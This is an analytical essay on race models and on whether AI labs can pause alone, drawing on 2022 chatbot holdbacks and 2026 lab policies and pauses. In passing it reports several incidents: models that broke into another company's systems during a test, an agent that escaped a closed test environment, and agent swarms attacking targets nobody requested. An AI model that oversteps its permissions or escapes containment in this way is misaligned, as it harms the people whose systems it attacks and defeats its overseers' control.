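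The danger needn't be very likely for this to happen. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, calculates that a 10% chance of catastrophe is enough if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, or a 1% chance if it is 99 times as bad.

These results support an agreement much more strongly than a lone pause. In every version of the game that Abraham and colleagues analyse, a country that expects its rival to accelerate wants to accelerate too. The rival's acceleration already brings the shared harm on both countries, so a country that holds back only reduces its own chance of winning. The same is true of the LessWrong post's game.

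Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start with a prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs. They make a mutual race worse because of its risks, and a lone victory less valuable because it may not bring lasting dominance. Racing is then no better than holding back if the rival also holds back, but if the rival races, their table still gives 1 for racing and 0 for holding back. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, but they consider such certainty unrealistic because a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

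Only Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, find conditions under which a selfish leader pauses even though its rival is racing. They assume that a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and that one that paused has none. A leader that is far enough ahead may therefore accept a lower chance of winning in exchange for a safe victory.

In an example based on Roussel and colleagues' formulas, the loser gets nothing, there is little technical uncertainty, and the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both countries race. If the leader pauses while the follower races, its chance falls to 62%. Pausing is still the leader's better choice if catastrophe is more than about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The follower would join the pause only if that ratio were at least 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races,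 an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

This is the best theoretical case for pausing alone, and it requires a big lead. When the two sides are level, the same formulas require catastrophe to be almost nine times as bad as winning is good before either would pause against a racing rival. The model also has only one round, so the leader can't resume when the follower gets close.

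### How far this fits 2022

None of these models describes what the labs did. In Gan's model, the leader stops improving its AI, whereas Google, Anthropic and OpenAI kept training theirs and withheld products. Any rival was therefore trying to catch up with a leader whose AI was still improving. A rival could also end the public's wait for a chatbot without catching up first, because OpenAI already had one of its own.

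Diffusion is the part of Gan's model that best fits Google's case, because rivals could keep learning from Google's papers. In the main scenario, halving the diffusion rate extends the longest lone pause from 12.0 to 15.2 months, which suggests that secrecy could have let Google hold back longer. But secrecy would have helped little against a rival with its own research and a model ready to release.

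Gan's result about early pauses fits the events of 2022 less well than their timing suggests. Those events came early, when AI systems were weak, but Gan's model starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering. Gan also assumes that computing power grows at the same rate during a pause. Holding products back longer in 2022 would probably have delayed some chip orders and the computing power needed to catch up. Withholding a product can slow investment while research continues, which is nearly the reverse of Gan's pause, where research stops but computing power keeps growing.

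The race model by Armstrong and colleagues captures the pressure that a close rival creates, but it assumes that the winner takes a prize nobody can contest. Second place in 2022 was worth a great deal, as Google and Anthropic found. The enmity term in the model was therefore presumably well below 1, and a small lead should have allowed more caution than the worst cases in the table imply. The prisoner's dilemma predicts Google's quick response to ChatGPT, but not its long wait beforehand.

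*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) comes closest to the events of 2022 because it allows for a delay between when a company gains a new ability and when outsiders can see it. If two companies have agreed to slow down, a longer delay lets a company that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. Secrecy therefore makes an agreement harder to sustain in this model, whereas it prevents a rush in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The labs had no such agreement in 2022, but one would have been hard to make if all of them had hidden their best models.

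Several of the numbers that matter most are guesses. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe, although the value of a pause depends mainly on that. The 75% risk at full speed is the AI Futures Project's judgement, and surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give medians of 5% to 10%. Nobody knows how bad a government or a company considers catastrophe compared with losing, either.

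The diffusion rate might be easier to estimate, since Epoch AI already tracks how far labs are behind one another. But those gaps come from periods when every lab kept training. Observing a catch-up time in Gan's sense would require a leading lab to stop training while its rivals continued, and none of the labs that held back chatbots in 2022 stopped training.

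## What labs and critics conclude about going slow alone

Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, but it now argues that a lab should not stop training on its own. It took that position in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic warned there that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors pushed ahead.

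The original policy, from September 2023, was stricter. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon, the company had to introduce stronger safeguards, which it treated as requirements for launching and training new models. Anthropic hoped that other labs would copy the policy and that evidence of dangerous abilities would persuade governments to act.

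OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied it, adopting broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Governments were harder to persuade, partly because the evidence was ambiguous. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't establish that the risk is high. Laboratory trials might, but they take so long that stronger models are available before they finish. Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to implement alone. RAND, an American research organisation, judged in a report that protecting a model from the most capable states was "currently not possible".

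The 2026 version therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. TIME reported that Anthropic kept one narrow promise about delay, which applies if its leaders believe both that the company leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Roussel and colleagues derived a similar condition, under which only a leader with a big lead has a selfish reason to pause alone.

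A LessWrong commenter responding to StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* made a numerical argument against stopping. Suppose Anthropic thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds very powerful AI first, and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If it has an even chance of being first, the overall chance of things going well is 70%, and dropping out lowers it to 60%.

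That calculation leaves out Anthropic's effect on other labs. If its presence makes them hurry, and hurrying subtracts more than ten points, dropping out is better. The 80% is also Anthropic's opinion of itself. Any lab that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make the same calculation and conclude that it should keep going.

### Whether 2022 supports that argument

The events of 2022 fit Anthropic's claim well as far as public release is concerned. The public got a chatbot when the least patient lab released one, and Google lowered its own standard soon afterwards.

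But the policy is about pausing training, and none of the labs did that in 2022. A lab that stops training eventually has no frontier model for safety research, so the evidence from 2022 understates the downsides of pausing training alone. It probably also understates the benefits, because rivals would have less to copy. It is hard to tell from this evidence which would be larger.

The pauses in the summer of 2026 are a better test. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

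Neither company lost its position, and by November their best public models were nearly level at the top of Epoch AI's index. But the pauses were short, and each company's main rival also paused that summer, so neither company learned what happens when only one of them stops.

Still, they suggest that a lab can slow down alone for a few weeks, though nobody has tried it for a year. The common claim that competitive pressure prevents any lab from doing so therefore looks too strong. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter that summer, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the American government to help build a way of slowing AI development. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories accepted that claim.

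### What restraint might buy besides time

A lab's restraint might be worthwhile even if it delays nothing, if it convinces others that the lab means what it says. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner made this case in *Decoding Intentions*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published in October 2023. The paper applies the theory of costly signals, which political scientists developed to explain how states convince each other of their sincerity.

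A company that cares nothing about safety can publish the same reassuring statement as one that cares a great deal, so outsiders learn little from it. Giving up revenue is harder to fake. Imbrie and colleagues describe several ways a company can make its commitments credible. It can make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, or spend money at the outset that it can't get back. It can also accept a cost that continues for as long as it keeps its word, or one that it will recover later if it behaves as promised. They count Anthropic's delay of Claude as a continuing cost, because the company kept losing possible sales while it waited.

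They also explained that the signal had so little effect because Anthropic mentioned the delay months after the decision, in the middle of a long document on its website, and hardly anyone noticed.

If the Reuters account is right, people at OpenAI had heard about Anthropic's chatbot but not that the company was holding it back. Anthropic's caution couldn't reassure a rival that didn't know about it, and news of the chatbot seems to have made OpenAI rush. This may have been a worse result than if OpenAI had heard nothing.

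There is no sign that the Claude holdback influenced a government either. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April 2026, is a more promising example. Axios credits its announcement with pushing the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. But the model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, which would have alarmed officials whether or not Anthropic was selling it. Withholding the model may have made the warning more believable, since companies don't usually turn away customers just to make an impression, but that is a smaller achievement than causing the government's reaction.

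#### Recruits and company culture

Dario Amodei makes a different claim for responsible behaviour: it attracts good people and makes rivals copy it. In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and says that once a few have, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top".

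The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he notes that candidates who want to seem a good cultural fit have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is known for. Other companies may then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

Amodei doesn't list the Claude holdback among the practices that attracted people, and few outsiders could have been drawn by it before Anthropic disclosed it in March 2023. The written policy is what rivals demonstrably copied. OpenAI restricted the cyber abilities of GPT-5.5 within weeks of the Mythos announcement, but it had just built a model with those abilities and had its own reasons to be careful.

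There is somewhat better evidence of an effect inside Anthropic. The company's old policy made certain safeguards mandatory, so its staff developed filters to block requests about chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic switched on the full set of protections for the relevant models in May 2025. It credits the policy with pushing it to do this. The threat of a delay is what helped, since a team that can't launch until its filters work will presumably work harder on them than a team that is merely waiting.

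#### Months of safety work

GPT-4 is the best example of a lab using extra time well. OpenAI reported that the finished model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to comply with requests for content it was supposed to refuse. Some of that improvement may have come from starting with a better model rather than from the safety work, and the figure doesn't separate the two. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used the same model and argued with users, is a rough example of a less careful launch.

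It is hard to identify any safety research that depended on keeping Claude from customers. Anthropic could have studied the model while selling it, as it has done ever since.

Amodei (2026) has since weakened the case himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that pausing or slowing AI "made little sense" when people proposed it in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models offer an almost endless supply of useful evidence.

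He was writing about slowing development, and Anthropic only delayed a release in 2022, so he isn't quite contradicting his own decision. But if extra months helped safety research so little at the time, avoiding a race was almost the only good reason to hold Claude back.

### Critics who want more than a delayed release

Some critics object that a lab which builds a frontier model and hides it is still racing. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic as racing to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) so that it can also lead a "race to the top" on safety standards. He argues that this encourages other labs to join both races, which he considers a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate.

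Amodei writes that the leading company has the most influence over other companies' safety practices, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is behind. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to insist on leading.

The Claude case supports these critics if the rumour did prompt ChatGPT's release. A rumour probably wouldn't have that effect in 2026, because every leading lab already knows that a stronger model would be worth having.

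Hidden models have also become a problem because they can do much more to help build their successors than an unreleased chatbot could in 2022. Today's models write code and run experiments for the labs that own them. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR thinks help from AI explains much of why Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. A lab that keeps a model from the public but uses it for research isn't slowing the frontier, and the public can't see how fast the frontier is moving.

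Other critics think restraint will achieve little until every leading developer joins in. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. American companies' lead over Chinese ones is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

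Lifland nonetheless wants a pause in AI research to start as soon as possible, before there is an agreement. The pause would gain some time and show China that the offer to negotiate was serious. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, he would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China, alongside efforts to slow China down.

This is the costly-signal argument applied to a country instead of a company. No lab made such an offer in 2022, so that year gives no evidence of how a rival would respond. Anthropic waited quietly and asked for nothing in return. A lone abstention has a small effect, but that is a weak reason not to go first if going first makes others more likely to follow. The real disagreement between critics and labs is over whether it does.

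### From pausing to pacing

In two essays, Amodei tries to find a compromise between carrying on and stopping. In September 2026, he called for "pacing the frontier", meaning improving models slowly enough for safety work to keep up, without halting training. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, known as recursive self-improvement, and that in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

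His plan had three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same sort of access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying what each side does.

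Anthropic committed only to the first step. That step doesn't slow anything by itself, but the other two would be hard to trust without it. Amodei thought an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of the technology industry, agreed that the race was dangerous but disagreed that Amodei should decide how to slow it. He pointed out that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown tends to benefit whoever is ahead. Safety advocates had another reason for suspicion in October, when a bill Anthropic had drafted leaked. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that they complained the bill would have made a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic agreed to revise it.

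#### Six weeks in November

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had gone further by postponing pre-training of its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the models' alignment and the security of their weights. He said no incident had prompted the decision, which makes it different from the summer's pauses. If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer.

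Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists several other measures. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the filters that catch misuse. It is moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to safety and security work, after moving dozens in recent months. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to improve later ones.

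The six-week delay, the headline measure, may be the least important of these. Lifland estimates that it will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay, though he suspects his model slightly underestimates the effect. The rest is lost because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT implied a similar loss.

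The 14-day wait has a larger effect in Lifland's model because it applies to every new AI model and interrupts the cycle in which each one helps build the next.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research arrives later by | Automation of nearly all white-collar work arrives later by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

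These are medians from very wide distributions. The second row also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland admits is generous. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that a lab's internal use of its models now matters more than when it starts the next training run.

Amodei argued that six weeks is a very substantial delay when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. This fairly describes what a lab gives up by delaying, since Anthropic took only about six weeks to match GPT-5.5 Pro in the spring. A delay that barely changes when dangerous AI arrives could therefore still change which company builds it first.

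Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News. Other news may have moved the price, but the sacrifice was not much of a costly signal, because the company ended the day worth more.

#### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) noted that it was the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release and thought the head of a leading AI lab worrying about the speed of AI sounded like satire.

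Altman and Greg Brockman argue in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. But they also argue for limits on how far superintelligence exceeds human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure of capability.

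OpenAI wants common rules because it expects cautious labs to fall behind without them, and it cites its own experience. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". She adds that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

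Amodei's proposals for a federal law are more detailed. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, submit to outside testing, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also impose the longer waiting period and let the government block models whose safeguards were too weak for their abilities. Lifland supports most of this, but would rather limit the computing power labs can use for AI research than rely on judgements about whether each model is safe enough.

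### What 2027 could show

Anthropic's new delay has little in common with its decision to hold back Claude.

| | Claude, 2022 | The next model, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What Anthropic delayed | The release of a trained model | The start of pre-training |
| When it told the public | March 2023, around the time the delay ended | During the delay |
| How long | About six months | At least six weeks |
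| What was to end it | Another company's chatbot, by Amodei's later account | Enough progress on security and alignment |
| What it asked of others | Nothing | A federal law |

Announcing the delay avoids the misunderstanding of 2022, but it doesn't prove that the restraint is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished one round of pre-training and moved its computers to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. The embedded evaluators could check more reliably whether the pause was real, if they can see how Anthropic used its computing power between November and January and are free to publish what they find.

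Public test scores won't help much, because six weeks of progress at the recent rate adds about 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index, well within the margin of error for a single model. The delayed model will also need post-training and testing after January, and many other decisions will affect its release date.

Rivals' behaviour will be easier to observe. If OpenAI or Google adopts a waiting period of its own, or postpones a training run without an incident forcing it to, that would be the first good evidence that one lab's restraint in training can spread. According to Constantin, Google DeepMind was crediting self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models the day before Amodei asked for a speed limit on such self-improvement. Since OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed training this autumn, Google's pace may determine how much those delays slow progress at the frontier.

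Anthropic's influence on Congress will take longer to judge. If Congress passed a law letting the government block a training run, labs would have less need to hold back alone, and Anthropic could reasonably claim some credit. Another round of hearings without a law would not change the labs' situation.

The most informative test would be a rival releasing a clearly better model while Anthropic was still dissatisfied with its own safeguards. OpenAI kept to its release schedule for GPT-2 in 2019 after others had released larger models, but it had little business to lose. Google's caution about chatbots ended about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. Anthropic now has public shareholders and a lead of days, and it has said it will extend the delay if it has to.
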